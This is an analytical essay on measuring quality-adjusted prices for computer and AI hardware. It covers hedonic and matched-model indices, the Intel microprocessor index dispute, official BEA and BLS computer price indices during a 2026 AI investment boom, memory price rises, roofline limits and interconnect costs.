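The matched-model index is flat because only the old chips were on sale in both years and their prices did not change. A hedonic regression on the chips launched each year gives a price proportional to speed ($\beta = 1$) and $\delta = -0.693$, so quality-adjusted prices fell 50%. That is correct for anyone who bought the new chips, since they got twice the speed for the same money.

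Running the regression on all six prices gives a third answer. The old chips look overpriced in year 2, which flattens the estimated relation between price and speed to $\beta = 0.6$. The dummy coefficient becomes −0.21, a price fall of 19%. If hardly anyone still buys the old chips, 19% understates the fall, because the regression gives an unsold chip as much weight as a popular one. If the company had halved the prices of its old chips at the launch, all three calculations would have given 50%.

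### The microprocessor dispute

Intel's pricing came to resemble this example during the 2000s. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2017), in *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?*, found that Intel cut list prices within a year for all the desktop processors it introduced in 2000 and 2001, about 60% of those it introduced from 2004 to 2009, and about 20% of those it introduced from 2010 to 2012. The official microprocessor index, a matched-model index, almost stopped falling.

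Nobody outside Intel could tell whether it had decided to earn more from its older chips or was giving large customers discounts that didn't appear on its price list. Byrne and colleagues argued that the official index would be wrong in both cases. They also pointed out that if quality-adjusted prices had been flat, new, better chips would have cost more than the chips they replaced. The average list price of newly introduced chips instead fell 11% a year from 2000 to 2013.

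For their own index, they took quarterly prices from Intel's lists for 1,000-chip orders and matched 177 desktop models to scores from SPEC, an industry body that times processors on standard tasks. They had scores for only about half the models, and those tended to be the more expensive ones. As a check, they built matched-model indices for chips with and without scores and found similar trends. They ran a separate regression for each pair of adjacent years and chained the results. Their preferred version used only prices from a chip's first four quarters on sale, when hidden discounts and falling sales were less likely to distort the result.

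| Average price change per year | 2000–2004 | 2004–2009 | 2009–2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonic, SPEC score, early prices | −42% | −46% | −42% |
| Hedonic, SPEC score, all prices | −40% | −42% | −27% |
| Hedonic, technical specifications, early prices | −41% | −18% | −14% |
| Official index | −48% | −26% | −6% |

All the methods agree for the years when Intel was still cutting the prices of old chips, which is strong evidence that the change in pricing caused much of the later gap between them. From 2009 to 2013, the preferred index falls 42% a year and the official index falls 6%. Over those four years, a price would fall by almost 90% at the preferred index's rate and by about 22% at the official one's.

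The case against the official index is convincing, but the estimated average decline of 42% a year is much less certain. Almost half of the total decline (in logs) between 2009 and 2013 comes from the 2010–2011 regression, whose coefficient of −1.027 implies a fall of 64% in one year. Without that pair of years, the average would be about 32%.

The index also depends on how steeply price rises with performance. In the later regressions, a chip with a 10% higher SPEC score sold for about 28% more, so the index counts a 10% gain in performance as a 28% gain in quality. Dividing price by performance gives a slower decline. List prices of new chips fell 11% a year and performance on parallel tasks rose 29% a year after 2004, so the price per unit of performance fell by about 31% a year. The steeper slope might be right for someone who needs one fast desktop computer and can't substitute two slow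 ones, but it makes less sense for AI developers, who run thousands of chips in parallel.

BLS economists later reproduced the regression and got an annual decline of 45% for 2009–2013, but they found that the estimate was sensitive to the choice of variables. Replacing SPEC's single-task score with its score for many simultaneous tasks reduced the decline to 30%, although Byrne and colleagues had reported very similar results with either score. Adding specifications such as the number of cores, cache memory and power reduced it to 9%. The economists tried all 512 combinations of nine variables and found an average decline of 14%, with the largest decline coming from the single-task score alone.

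They objected partly because this score leaves out much of what buyers pay for. Three Intel chips with nearly identical single-task scores sold for $117, $339 and $999. The expensive ones had more cores and scored much higher on simultaneous tasks.

The BLS economists also favoured the larger regressions because they explained more of the variation in prices. This is a weaker argument, because a regression can explain price differences between chips very well and still mismeasure how much chips improved from one year to the next. In the nine-variable version, a higher single-task score went with a lower price in every pair of years, so its coefficients can hardly be what buyers were willing to pay for each feature.

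*Hedonic Price Indexes under Static Pricing* (Adams and Sawyer, 2024) reports that among Intel desktop processors priced between $200 and $299, the average score on PassMark, another performance test, rose from 3,484 in early 2009 to 11,221 in late 2019. That is about 11.5% a year, so the price of a given level of performance fell by about 10% a year. That decline is much closer to the BLS estimates than to 42%, though the data cover a longer period and come from a different test.

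The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) changed its method in January 2018 and explained the change in *PPI Introduces Hedonic Price Estimation for Integrated Microcircuits Indexes* (2018). For desktop processors, it now compares adjacent quarters with a time-dummy regression that always includes the PassMark score. It chooses the other characteristics by testing how well different combinations predict prices left out of the fitting. For the first regression, which had 81 observations, this procedure selected cores and threads, and the estimated price rise for the quarter was 0.7%. BLS planned to repeat the selection each quarter, so the characteristics can change.

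BLS economists applied the new method to earlier data and found that desktop processor prices fell about 11% a year from 2009 to 2017. With that adjustment, the official microprocessor index would have fallen 39% between January 2009 and March 2015, instead of 31%. The economists concluded that the old method had understated the decline, though not dramatically.

### What can distort a hedonic index

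The theory assumes that people pay only for what a computer does for them now, but Feenstra and Knittel argue that they also pay for what it will do later. Someone who expects more demanding software next year may "overbuy" memory or speed today. The price then includes the value of capacity that sits idle at first, but a hedonic index counts that capacity as useful immediately. The index therefore overstates the fall in the cost of the services a buyer gets with current software.

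They tested this with monthly data on desktop computers from August 1997 to September 2001 and purchase records from the University of California, Davis. Before 2000, the BLS-style hedonic index generally fell faster than their estimate of the true price of computing services. By the end of 2001, the two matched closely for some starting months. The bias in their data was therefore not permanent, though the evidence comes from one university.

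AI chips seem vulnerable to the same bias. A developer may pay extra for 4-bit arithmetic before its researchers can train reliably with it. A hedonic index would count the improvement when the chip went on sale, though any gain in useful training might come a generation later. A forecaster relying on the index would then date the progress too early.

The regression leaves out some of what buyers value. In the BLS desktop study, one manufacturer's computers sold for about $805 less than a baseline brand's with the same listed specifications. BLS attributes such differences to things like name recognition, loyalty and marketing. For AI chips, the obvious omission is software. If a chip with mature programming tools sells for more than an equally fast rival, and the regression has no measure of those tools, the premium will show up in the coefficient for some other feature or for the brand.

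The estimated value of a characteristic can also change quickly. In Byrne and colleagues' regressions, the coefficient on performance rose from 0.9 in 2001–2002 to almost 4 in 2004–2005, then fell to 2.3 a year later. Their alternative regressions, on technical specifications, showed almost no gain in quality from 2010 to 2013. Clock speed had stopped rising after 2004 because of heat, and these regressions largely missed the other ways Intel improved its chips. Regressions over two adjacent periods are less affected by changing coefficients, but each has fewer observations.

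Prices reflect profit margins as well as quality. Holdway describes how Intel made a cheaper version of its 486 processor by disabling the part that handled fractional numbers, so that it could sell to price-conscious buyers without losing its high margin on the full version. The gap between the two prices depended on how Intel wanted to divide its market, but in a regression it would appear as the value of fractional arithmetic. Margins can also change over time. If competition forces a seller to accept less profit, a hedonic index falls even though the technology hasn't improved. The index correctly measures what buyers pay, but a forecaster who extrapolates the fall as technical progress will predict too much further decline once margins can't shrink any more.

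Nordhaus, whose long-run estimates appeared in the previous section, rejected hedonic regression partly because the features that determine performance keep changing. He instead divided price by measured performance, as Coyle and Hampton (2023) do in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*. They matched the release prices of processors to four SPEC scores. Their results, converted to ordinary percentages, are as follows.

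| Change per year in price per unit of performance | 2000–2005 | 2005–2015 | 2015–2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole numbers, many tasks at once | −44% | −22% | −11% |
| Whole numbers, one task | −22% | −13% | −5% |
| Fractional numbers, many tasks at once | −45% | −21% | −9% |
| Fractional numbers, one task | −30% | −17% | +15% |

A benchmark measures what a user gets, so it can capture improvements that a list of specifications misses. But whoever builds the index still has to choose which users the benchmark should represent. From 2015 to 2022, computing became cheaper by some benchmarks and more expensive by others.

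Coyle and Hampton also estimated that the price of 32-bit arithmetic on GPUs fell about 17% a year from 2015 to 2022, compared with an average of 3% for ordinary processors. They had no sales data to weight the two, so they tried different assumptions about how fast GPU use had grown. The combined price fell about 4% a year if GPUs made up 5% of computing by the end of the period, and about 17% a year if they made up half. An index without quantities is therefore a poor measure of what the typical buyer paid when a new kind of product takes over a market.

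### Could anyone build a hedonic index for AI chips?

The price of a given AI chip falls more slowly than the price of computing, a pattern that also distorted the old microprocessor index. According to Epoch AI, the H100's price fell only about 7% a year after inflation, while the average price of a bit-operation fell about 29% a year as buyers moved to newer chips. A matched-model index would miss most of the 29% decline.

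Nobody appears to have published a hedonic index for AI accelerators. The closest equivalents track fixed products. Hashrate Index's *Announcement* introduces price series for complete machines with eight H100s or eight B300s, including separate series for new and refurbished H100 machines. These should be useful to someone buying or selling one of those machines, but they don't measure how much better a B300 machine is than an H100 machine, which forecasters need to know.

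A proper hedonic index would need the prices customers actually paid, the number of chips sold at each price, and several models on sale in every period. The regression would have to include speed at each precision, memory capacity, memory bandwidth, interconnect and power use. Speed measured by running a standard set of training and inference jobs on every chip would be even better.

There are too few AI chips to estimate a detailed hedonic regression reliably. Epoch AI's series has 24 chips from six designers, spread over three years. A regression with six characteristics, a constant, one time dummy and five designer dummies would have 13 coefficients to estimate. *Hedonic Prices and Quality Adjusted Price Indices Powered by AI* (Bajari, Cen and colleagues, 2023) uses machine learning to extract product characteristics from large amounts of text and images. That helps when there are many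 products whose features are hard to list, but the features of AI chips are easy to list, and the method doesn't solve the problem of having so few chips to compare.

Adams and Sawyer's simulations suggest that small samples can cause large errors. They modelled Intel's market in late 2017, with 104 processor models over two quarters. The true price fall for the quarter was about 1.6%, and the simplest time-dummy regression was typically off by about 1.1 percentage points. If the error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, using only 24 models would roughly double the error. More elaborate regressions were less accurate, even when each was judged against the result it would give with unlimited data. One of them became more accurate than the simple version only with about 500 observations.

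New generations also tend to improve several features at once. The GB300 has more memory than the GB200 and faster 4-bit arithmetic, so the difference between their prices can't show how much buyers value either improvement. Because there are few such pairs, the coefficients would depend heavily on which chips were in the sample.

The choice of coefficient relating quality to speed could greatly change the quality-adjusted price. A GB200 has about 2.5 times the 16-bit speed of an H100 and costs about 1.4 times as much. If quality rises in proportion to speed (a coefficient of 1), the GB200 is 44% cheaper for its quality. With a coefficient of 0.5 it is only 12% cheaper, and with a coefficient of 2 it is 78% cheaper. Existing prices don't determine the coefficient, and adding Google's chips doesn't help, because Nvidia's prices include the seller's margin and Google's procurement costs don't.

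Nvidia's dominance, like Intel's, makes its price list a poor guide to what features are worth. Export rules add another distortion. A regression would understate how much buyers value speed if it included the H20, the weakened chip Nvidia made for China, without accounting for those rules.

The prices themselves are also uncertain, because big customers negotiate in private. Estimates of the H100's price in 2023 differ by about as much as the price of a bit-operation falls in a year. Launch prices, which Our World in Data uses, at least fit Byrne and colleagues' preference for prices from early in a chip's life, but they would still be misleading if launch discounts grew or shrank from one generation to the next.

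An official agency could perhaps collect confidential prices, but it would need sellers to cooperate. Holdway recounts that before 1997, companies making up a major part of the computer-processor market didn't respond to BLS's survey. The official index fell 2.9% a year from the mid-1980s to 1996, while an index built from purchased price data fell 35%. BLS then began using published prices to fill the gap. If Nvidia declined to take part, an index of AI chips would also be missing a major part of its market.

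For now, the most workable option is to keep the hedonic idea but take the weights from engineering tests instead of regression. Someone could run the same training and inference jobs on each new chip and its predecessor, then divide each chip's price by the work it completed. For buyers who use thousands of chips at once, it is reasonable to assume that a chip that does twice the work is worth twice as much, apart from savings on power, space and networking. This method would count extra memory when it speeds up the job, which peak operations per dollar can't do. It would still require accurate prices and a decision about which jobs to run.

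## Official computer prices during the AI boom

The official price index for business computers rose 5%, from 102.65 in the first quarter of 2025 to 107.76 in the first quarter of 2026, with 2017 as 100, according to the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the national accounts. About two-thirds of the rise came in the first quarter of 2026.

Prices of computers and related equipment were still rising in the third quarter of 2026, at an annual rate of 13.1%, or about 3% in three months, according to Baker (2026), *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*. BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) later raised GDP growth for the quarter from 3.4% to 4.3%, partly because of higher investment, so the computer figure may have changed too. The index levels date from May 2026 and are also open to revision. BEA's *Preview of the 2026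 Annual Update of the National Economic Accounts* (2026) scheduled a revision of all figures from 2021 to early 2026 for that September.

The decades-long decline in computer prices had mostly ended before the AI boom, although Baker writes that it lasted until then. The annual index from the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis fell from about 814,000 in 1959 to 100 in 2017, or about 14% a year. Over the next four years it fell only 2% in total. It then rose 3.7% in 2022, before the AI boom had properly begun, and another 2.3% over the three years to 2025. AI demand may therefore explain the jump in 2026, but not the end of the long decline.

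### How BEA builds the index

To estimate spending, BEA takes manufacturers' shipments, subtracts exports and adds imports. It then removes what consumers, governments and other producers bought, and adds the costs of transport and distribution. To get quantities, it divides spending by price indices from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS).

The methods handbook of the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis, last updated for this category in 2019, lists ten of these indices. Six are producer price indices, which cover goods made in the US: multi-user host computers (which include servers), portable computers, desktops and workstations, storage devices, terminals, and other peripherals. The other four are import price indices for computers, storage devices, displays, and printers.

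AI chips don't appear on the list. BEA treats semiconductors as intermediate goods, so an Nvidia chip counts as investment only once it is part of a finished machine. An AI server presumably falls under host computers if it was assembled in the US, and under imported computers if not.

BLS uses hedonic regression to adjust some of these prices for quality. BLS's *Quality-Adjusting Computer Prices in the Producer Price Index*, which dates from 2009 or earlier, explains that 37 models then represented the whole US computer industry in the index, too few for a regression. BLS staff instead used other data to estimate separate regressions for portables, desktops, smaller servers and large computers, which they updated every three to six months. They used the results only to adjust the prices manufacturers reported.

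BLS began using hedonic estimates for server processors in July 2018, according to its *PPI Introduces Hedonic Price Estimation for Server Microprocessors*. Its *PPI Modifies Hedonic Quality Adjustment for Microprocessors* describes a correction for bias that BLS added in January 2024. But the ten indices that BEA uses for computer investment don't include any for processors, so these improvements don't directly affect BEA's measure of computer investment. BLS does not appear to have published a hedonic model for AI servers or an account of how it adjusts the prices of imported ones.

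No agency publishes the share of AI servers in its computer price basket. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) explain in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* that the national accounts usually capture only a broad technology sector, because AI is mixed in with other equipment and software.

Spending data allow a rough guess at AI servers' share of business spending on computers. That spending rose 34.6% in the year to early 2025, and U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis figures show a further 73.3% rise the year after, making it 2.3 times as large as two years earlier. If businesses bought no AI servers in early 2024 and their other computer spending has since grown 10% a year, AI servers would make up 48% of the total by early 2026. The true share would be higher if some of the 2024 spending was already on AI, which is almost certain. Faster growth in other computer spending would lower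 the share, to 38% if that growth were 20% a year.

### Why the index rises while chips improve

Epoch AI's trend of 45% more performance per dollar each year, before adjusting for inflation, means that the price of a unit of performance falls 31% a year. The official index rose 5%. Even if temporary cost pressure caused that entire rise, the index would have been flat without it, so the main thing to explain is why the index doesn't show the 31% fall.

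**Non-AI equipment.** The basket also includes laptops, printers and monitors, according to BEA's list of inputs. If AI servers make up half the basket and their quality-adjusted price fell 31%, the price of everything else would have to rise about 60% for the total to rise 5%. If AI servers make up a quarter of the basket, the required rise is 21%. Neither seems likely for that period. The producer price index for the whole US computer industry rose less than 2% between July and November 2025, according to *Producer Price Index by Industry* on FRED, a data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. Ordinary equipment must reduce the effect of falling AI prices on the total, but it probably can't cancel it.

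The US imports much of its AI hardware, as Carpinelli and colleagues document. BEA's price index for imported computers and parts, in FRED's *Imports of goods*, rose 7.8% in the year to early 2026, faster than the investment index. This fits the view that imports pushed the investment index up, but the official evidence is inconsistent. BEA's import index rose 5.2% in the first quarter of 2026 alone, while the BLS index in FRED's *Import Price Index (NAICS)* rose only 0.1% between December and March. BEA's category includes parts, which might explain the difference. Being imported doesn't make a chip improve more slowly, so imports can hide a fall in quality-adjusted prices only if statisticians adjust them for quality less thoroughly than domestic goods, and that they do so is an inference.

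Barbarino, Diercks and Miran (2026), in *Measurement of “Computer Software and Accessories” Inflation*, report that the producer price index for storage devices, one of BEA's inputs, has risen sharply since late 2025, and they attribute the rise largely to data center construction. Buyers of ordinary computers have also paid more. Rugaber (2026), in *Massive AI buildout poses latest inflation threat as consumers pay more*, reports that Apple raised laptop and iPad prices by about 15% to 25% in June 2026 and blamed memory and storage costs.

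Memory prices are therefore a documented reason for the recent rise, though nobody has published how much they contributed. They rose too late to explain the whole gap between the official index and Epoch AI's measure of performance per dollar. That measure almost doubled between 2024 and 2025, yet the official index was already 1.6% higher in 2025 than in 2024.

A Minneapolis Fed study found that AI demand raised consumer prices for video and information processing equipment more than tariffs did, according to The News International's *AI hardware demand adds 0.4% to US inflation* (2026). This is only indirect evidence about servers. Tariffs may have mattered more in 2025. Between the first and last quarters of that year, the index for all business information processing equipment in FRED's *Gross Private Domestic Investment* rose 3.0%, while computers rose only 1.6%. Tariffs would affect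 many kinds of equipment, so they fit this pattern better than a shortage of AI hardware does. However, BLS normally records import prices before duty, so tariffs would affect the index mainly through what US producers charge. Their contribution to the computer index remains an inference, and even a large one would not explain why computer prices did not fall as expected.

**Seller margins.** Carpinelli and colleagues describe the main parts of the hardware industry as oligopolies with high profit margins. Those margins can't explain much of the gap by themselves, because Epoch AI's prices for Nvidia chips include Nvidia's margin too. But businesses invest in whole servers, whose performance per dollar may have risen only 1.35-fold from the H100 to the GB200, compared with 1.8-fold for the chips alone. If that proportion held generally, the 45% annual trend would shrink to about 21%, and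 the price of server performance would fall 17% a year instead of 31%. Korinek and McKelvey's figures for US AI spending and capacity imply a similar fall of about 20%. The difference between chips and servers might account for over two-fifths of the gap, although the server prices are uncertain.

Probably the most important remaining explanation, also an inference, is that new machines enter the index without a quality comparison. When a new server replaces an old one, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) has to decide how much of the price difference reflects better quality, usually by asking the producer what the improvement cost. BLS lists servers among the products for which it has used hedonics when producers can't or won't supply that cost, but says limited staff and data have restricted its use of the method.

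The choice can even determine whether the measured price rises or falls. This would happen if a $420,000 server replaced a $300,000 one, cost $60,000 more to make, and did 2.5 times as much work.

| Treatment of the new server | Recorded price change |
|---|---|
| As the same product | +40% |
| Subtract the extra production cost | +20% |
| Treat the whole price difference as quality | 0% |
| Divide the price by the work done | −44% |

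Any mixture of the first three treatments would produce a flat or rising index. A hedonic model fitted to ordinary servers might not do much better, because it would probably have no variable for the speed of AI chips. The explanation has a precedent, since the old microprocessor index missed quality gains in a similar way. To confirm it, BLS would have to show which AI servers are in its samples and how it compared each with its predecessor.

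### Deflating the same spending in different ways

Spending rose 73.3%, or 65.4% after deflation, according to the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis. The table recalculates the deflated rise for different AI server shares of this spending, using Epoch AI's trend for AI servers and the official 5% price rise for everything else.

| AI share of spending | Implied price change | Growth in real computing investment |
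|---|---|---|
| None (official index) | +5% | 65% |
| One quarter | −5% | 83% |
| One half | −15% | 104% |
| Three quarters | −23% | 126% |
| All (operations per dollar) | −31% | 151% |

In the last row, real investment grows more than twice as fast as in the official figure, but this calculation applies AI chip prices even to printers and laptops. If the AI share is one half, growth is about 104% using chip prices, or 86% using the slower improvement in whole servers. A figure between these seems more reasonable than either end of the table. The estimate is still rough because Epoch AI's series stops at the end of 2025 and the AI share is a guess.

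Estimates of real growth also depend on the period used to measure the trend in performance per dollar. Real investment in computers grew at an annual rate of 37.4% in the third quarter of 2026, according to *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026). Adding back Baker's 13.1% price rise gives spending growth of about 55%. Deflating that by Epoch AI's long-run trend in performance per dollar gives real growth of 125%. But performance per dollar was growing at only about 10% a year at the end of 2025. If that rate still held in the third quarter of 2026, real growth would be about 70%.

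Errors in measuring computer prices don't necessarily make US GDP growth wrong by similar amounts, because GDP includes investment but subtracts imports. If a business imports a $100,000 server and statisticians miss a doubling of its quality, they understate real investment and real imports equally, and the errors cancel. They don't cancel when the investment and import deflators have different errors, or when the server is made in the US. Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) calculates that computer and software investment added about as much to GDP growth in the third quarter of 2026 as imports of computers and semiconductors subtracted.

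The error matters more for productivity estimates. BEA uses its investment figures to estimate the country's stock of capital, which economists use to work out how much growth came from having more equipment and how much came from using it better. If the deflator misses quality improvements, the stock of computers appears to grow more slowly than it does, and economists attribute some of the growth it produces to higher productivity.

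### The statisticians' reply

One defense of the index is that it was designed for the national accounts, not for measuring the cost of training an AI model. BEA's *Concepts and Methods of the U.S. National Income and Product Accounts* (2021) describes accounts that measure the economy's output, income and saving. For that purpose, a deflator has to cover the computers that all businesses buy, including accountants' laptops and supermarkets' servers. Deflating those purchases by peak operations per dollar would make them look far more productive than they are. BEA is also cautious with its own computer figures, publishing only indices and percentage changes rather than inflation-adjusted dollar amounts, because computer prices and quantities change so much.

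This reply is a good reason not to use the index to forecast training compute, but a weaker defence of how the index treats AI servers. Real investment is supposed to measure the quantity of equipment that businesses acquire, adjusted for quality, so an AI server that does twice the work for the same price should count as more equipment. Economists can reasonably disagree about whether twice the peak speed means twice the work, but making no adjustment would be hard to defend.

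BEA does change deflators when they fit badly. It used the consumer price index for software to deflate consumer spending on software. Barbarino and colleagues showed that this index also covered flash drives and blank discs, which were not in BEA's spending category. The index rose at an annual rate of 73% between November 2025 and March 2026, and they estimated that storage media caused between a tenth and a quarter of the increase. In the preview of its September 2026 update, BEA announced a replacement for that deflator but listed no new one for business computers.

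## The case for pricing memory and data movement

Memory costs helped push up official computer prices in 2026, and memory also limits how much work an AI chip can do. In many AI workloads, the arithmetic units are idle most of the time because data haven't arrived from memory or other chips. Raising a chip's peak operations per second won't speed up such a workload, so a falling price per peak operation overstates how much cheaper the work has become. The alternative is to price the scarce resource, which may be memory capacity, memory bandwidth or the links between chips.

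### The roofline rule

Suppose a task needs $W$ operations and moves $Q$ bytes between memory and the arithmetic units. On a chip with peak speed $P$ and memory bandwidth $B$, the arithmetic takes at least $W/P$ seconds and the data transfer at least $Q/B$ seconds. A well-programmed chip does both at once, so the slower one sets the total time. Dividing $W$ by that time gives the highest speed the chip can reach:

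$$S = \frac{W}{\max(W/P,\; Q/B)} = \min\left(P,\; B \times \frac{W}{Q}\right)$$

$W/Q$ is the number of operations per byte moved. Computer architects call the relationship between this ratio and achievable speed the roofline rule, because its graph slopes upwards and then goes flat.

Nvidia's B300 can perform up to 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations per second and move up to 7.7 trillion bytes per second to or from memory, according to Del Sozzo and colleagues. A workload must therefore perform at least 292 operations per byte moved to keep the arithmetic units busy.

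Training consists mostly of multiplying large matrices. Multiplying two square matrices with 8,192 rows each takes about $1.1 \times 10^{12}$ operations. Reading both and writing the result moves about 400 megabytes, so the chip does about 2,700 operations per byte moved. The arithmetic takes 0.49 milliseconds and the data transfer only 0.05 milliseconds.

Generating text is very different, because a language model produces one token at a time and each token depends on the ones before it. When the chip serves a single user, it must read every parameter for every token, and it does only one multiplication and one addition with each parameter. At two bytes per parameter, that is one operation per byte.

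| B300, 16-bit numbers | Large matrix multiplication | Generating text for one user |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per byte | 2,700 | 1 |
| Highest achievable speed (trillion operations per second) | 2,250 | 7.7 |
| Share of peak | 100% | 0.3% |
| Gain from doubling peak speed | 100% | none |
| Gain from doubling bandwidth | none | 100% |

A model with 100 billion parameters takes up 200 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter. The B300 needs 26 milliseconds to read all the parameters from memory, and it must do this for each token, so it can generate at most about 38 tokens per second for one user. If arithmetic were the only limit, it could generate over 11,000.

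### How much memory a dollar buys

Memory has improved much more slowly than arithmetic over the long run. Del Sozzo and colleagues collected specifications for 102 Nvidia data center GPUs, from the Tesla C870 of 2007 to the B300 of 2025, and found release prices for 68 of them. They fitted an exponential trend to each specification, weighting every model equally regardless of sales. 16-bit speed doubled every 1.43 years, memory capacity every 3.29 years and memory bandwidth every 3.41 years. Release prices doubled every five years, so memory per dollar improved little.

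| What a dollar's worth of GPU provides | Growth per year | Doubling time | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations per second | 40.8% | 2.0 years | 31-fold |
| Memory capacity | 9.0% | 8.0 years | 2.4-fold |
| Memory bandwidth | 7.8% | 9.2 years | 2.1-fold |

These rates use launch prices without adjusting for inflation. The bandwidth trend is much less certain than the trend in operations. The bandwidth trend accounts for 40% of the variation in bandwidth per dollar, while the trend in 16-bit operations per dollar accounts for 90%. One reason may be that the sample mixes cheaper chips that use graphics memory with expensive ones that use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory Nvidia adopted for its top data center chips in 2016.

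Arithmetic grew much faster than bandwidth while Nvidia was introducing and enlarging its tensor cores, but the two have grown at about the same rate since the H100. The P100 of 2016 needed about 26 operations per byte to reach its 16-bit peak. The H100 of 2022 needed about 295, and the B300 needs 292. A GB200 has about 2.4 times the H100's bandwidth and costs about 1.4 times as much, so bandwidth per dollar rose about 1.7-fold, while 16-bit operations per dollar rose 1.8-fold. Extrapolating the long-run gap therefore assumes that the next generations will look more like those before 2022 than the latest one.

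Economists at the Federal Reserve have also started tracking both costs. In *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) use Epoch AI's data to plot the price of leading GPUs per unit of bandwidth and per unit of arithmetic speed, and describe a steep fall in GPU costs in recent years.

At Epoch AI's 2025 price of $26,000, an H100 costs about $26 per trillion operations per second and about $7.80 per gigabyte per second of bandwidth. These figures can't be added together, because each divides the price of the whole chip by one of its features. They also don't show how a chip's price changes when memory becomes more expensive. Soto and colleagues therefore also track the export prices of Korean memory, since Samsung and SK Hynix supply about 70% of the world's DRAM, the type of memory used to make HBM.

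### The memory price surge

Epoch AI estimates that high-bandwidth memory (HBM) rose from 52% of the component cost of AI chips in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025. The dies that do the arithmetic accounted for only 13–14% throughout. If the errors in the cost estimates for memory and the other components all pushed memory's share in the same direction, it could have been as low as 54% or as high as 73% in late 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) attributes the rise to newer chips carrying more memory. The B300 has 288 gigabytes, about twice as much as the H200.

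Memory makes up a much smaller share of the price buyers pay than of production cost, because the price includes the chip designers' profit margins. HBM cost the four designers in Epoch AI's data roughly $32 billion in 2025, about a sixth of the $196 billion that buyers spent on AI chips. If HBM doubled in price and designers passed on the extra cost dollar for dollar, chips would cost about 16% more. That would cancel about five months of the usual 45% annual growth in operations per dollar. If designers kept their percentage margins instead, chip prices would rise by about 60%, which would cancel well over a year of growth.

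The second outcome has become more plausible since memory prices began rising sharply. SemiAnalysis reported that contract prices in early 2026 were on course to reach about four times their level a year earlier for LPDDR5 and five times for DDR5, two common types of DRAM. Server makers responded by raising AI server prices by much more than their component costs had risen.

An eight-gigabit chip of DDR4, an older type of memory, cost $1.65 for personal computers in April 2025 and $27.50 in October 2026, according to 권 (2026) in *수출 42.7%가 반도체…AI가 끌고 가격이 밀었다*, a Korean news report. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* cites an estimate by the research firm Counterpoint that DRAM revenue rose 369% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while shipments rose about 4%. These figures imply that the average price rose to about 4.5 times its level a year earlier, and that higher prices accounted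 for nearly all the revenue growth.

The increases have since slowed. Korean semiconductor export prices rose 14.1% in the third quarter of 2026, about a third of the pace in each of the two previous quarters (이데일리, *반도체값 숨고르기…상승률 3분의 1로 둔화*, 2026). DRAM export prices rose another 5.5% in October, according to Bank of Korea figures (김, *환율·유가 떨어지니…10월 수입물가 한달 만에 하락*, 2026). The price of a 16-gigabit DDR5 chip rose from $45 in July to $51 in November (박, *韓 11월 수출 1216억달러 '역대 최대'…반도체가 절반 넘었다*, 2026).

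The research firm TrendForce expects conventional DRAM contract prices to rise 10–15% in the last quarter of 2026, or 15–20% including HBM, according to 第一财经's *机构：北美CSP追加订单驱动，第三季度DRAM产业营收季增24.5%* (2026). It must therefore expect HBM prices to rise faster than the rest. Long-term agreements with price caps cover almost half of purchases, so a large cloud company may pay much less than these market prices.

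TrendForce forecasts that general DRAM prices will rise 5–10% in the first quarter of 2027 and no more than 5% a quarter by the second half, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). It expects HBM4, the next generation of high-bandwidth memory, to cost $3 to $5.50 per gigabit. At those prices, 288 gigabytes would cost between $6,900 and $12,700, more than the $6,400 Epoch AI estimated for producing an entire B200, memory included.

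Some forecasts of memory spending seem too extreme. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that DRAM and flash storage will account for 47% of large cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027, as it expects total spending to grow by 50% in 2027. This implies that their spending on everything else, including processors, networks and buildings, will fall by about 9% that year, which is hard to reconcile with plans to keep building data centers quickly.

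A better argument for watching memory prices is that memory supply is harder to expand. The four chip designers used nearly all the HBM produced in the second half of 2025 but only about 11% of the world's capacity for making the most advanced logic chips, according to Epoch AI. They can get more logic capacity by outbidding phone makers, but more HBM requires new factories. An industry source told 권 that large amounts of new memory capacity won't arrive before late 2027 or early 2028. Until then, the price of memory may be a better indicator than the price of arithmetic of how fast computing capacity can grow.

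### The links between chips

Large training runs also have to move data between chips. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the performance of leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months, and about half of this growth came from adding chips. The number of chips in a leading system grew 1.6-fold a year, and one system had reached 200,000 chips.

Interconnect costs are hard to isolate. Epoch AI's chip-component figures exclude network switches, network cards and racks. Informal estimates put a rack of 72 GB200 chips at about $4 million, or about $5 million with its share of the network that joins the racks. By those estimates, the network between racks accounts for about a fifth of spending on computing hardware. The full share of interconnect must be higher, because the price of a rack includes the fast links inside it.

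The cost per chip also tends to rise with the size of the cluster. In a standard tree-shaped network of 64-port switches, two layers of switches can connect 2,048 chips at full speed, and three layers can connect 65,536. Adding the third layer raises the number of switches per chip by two-thirds, a cost that a price series for single chips doesn't include.

A version of the roofline rule shows when the network becomes the limit. Suppose that $n$ chips train a model in groups of $g$, and each group holds one copy of the model. In each training step, the groups process a total of $T$ tokens and then average the changes they want to make to the parameters. A chip does about $6NT/n$ operations per step for a model with $N$ parameters. It sends about $4N/g$ bytes, because it handles $N/g$ parameters at two bytes each and has to send them twice, once to combine the changes and once to share the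 result. The number of operations per byte sent is therefore

$$\frac{6NT/n}{4N/g} = \frac{1.5\,g\,T}{n}$$

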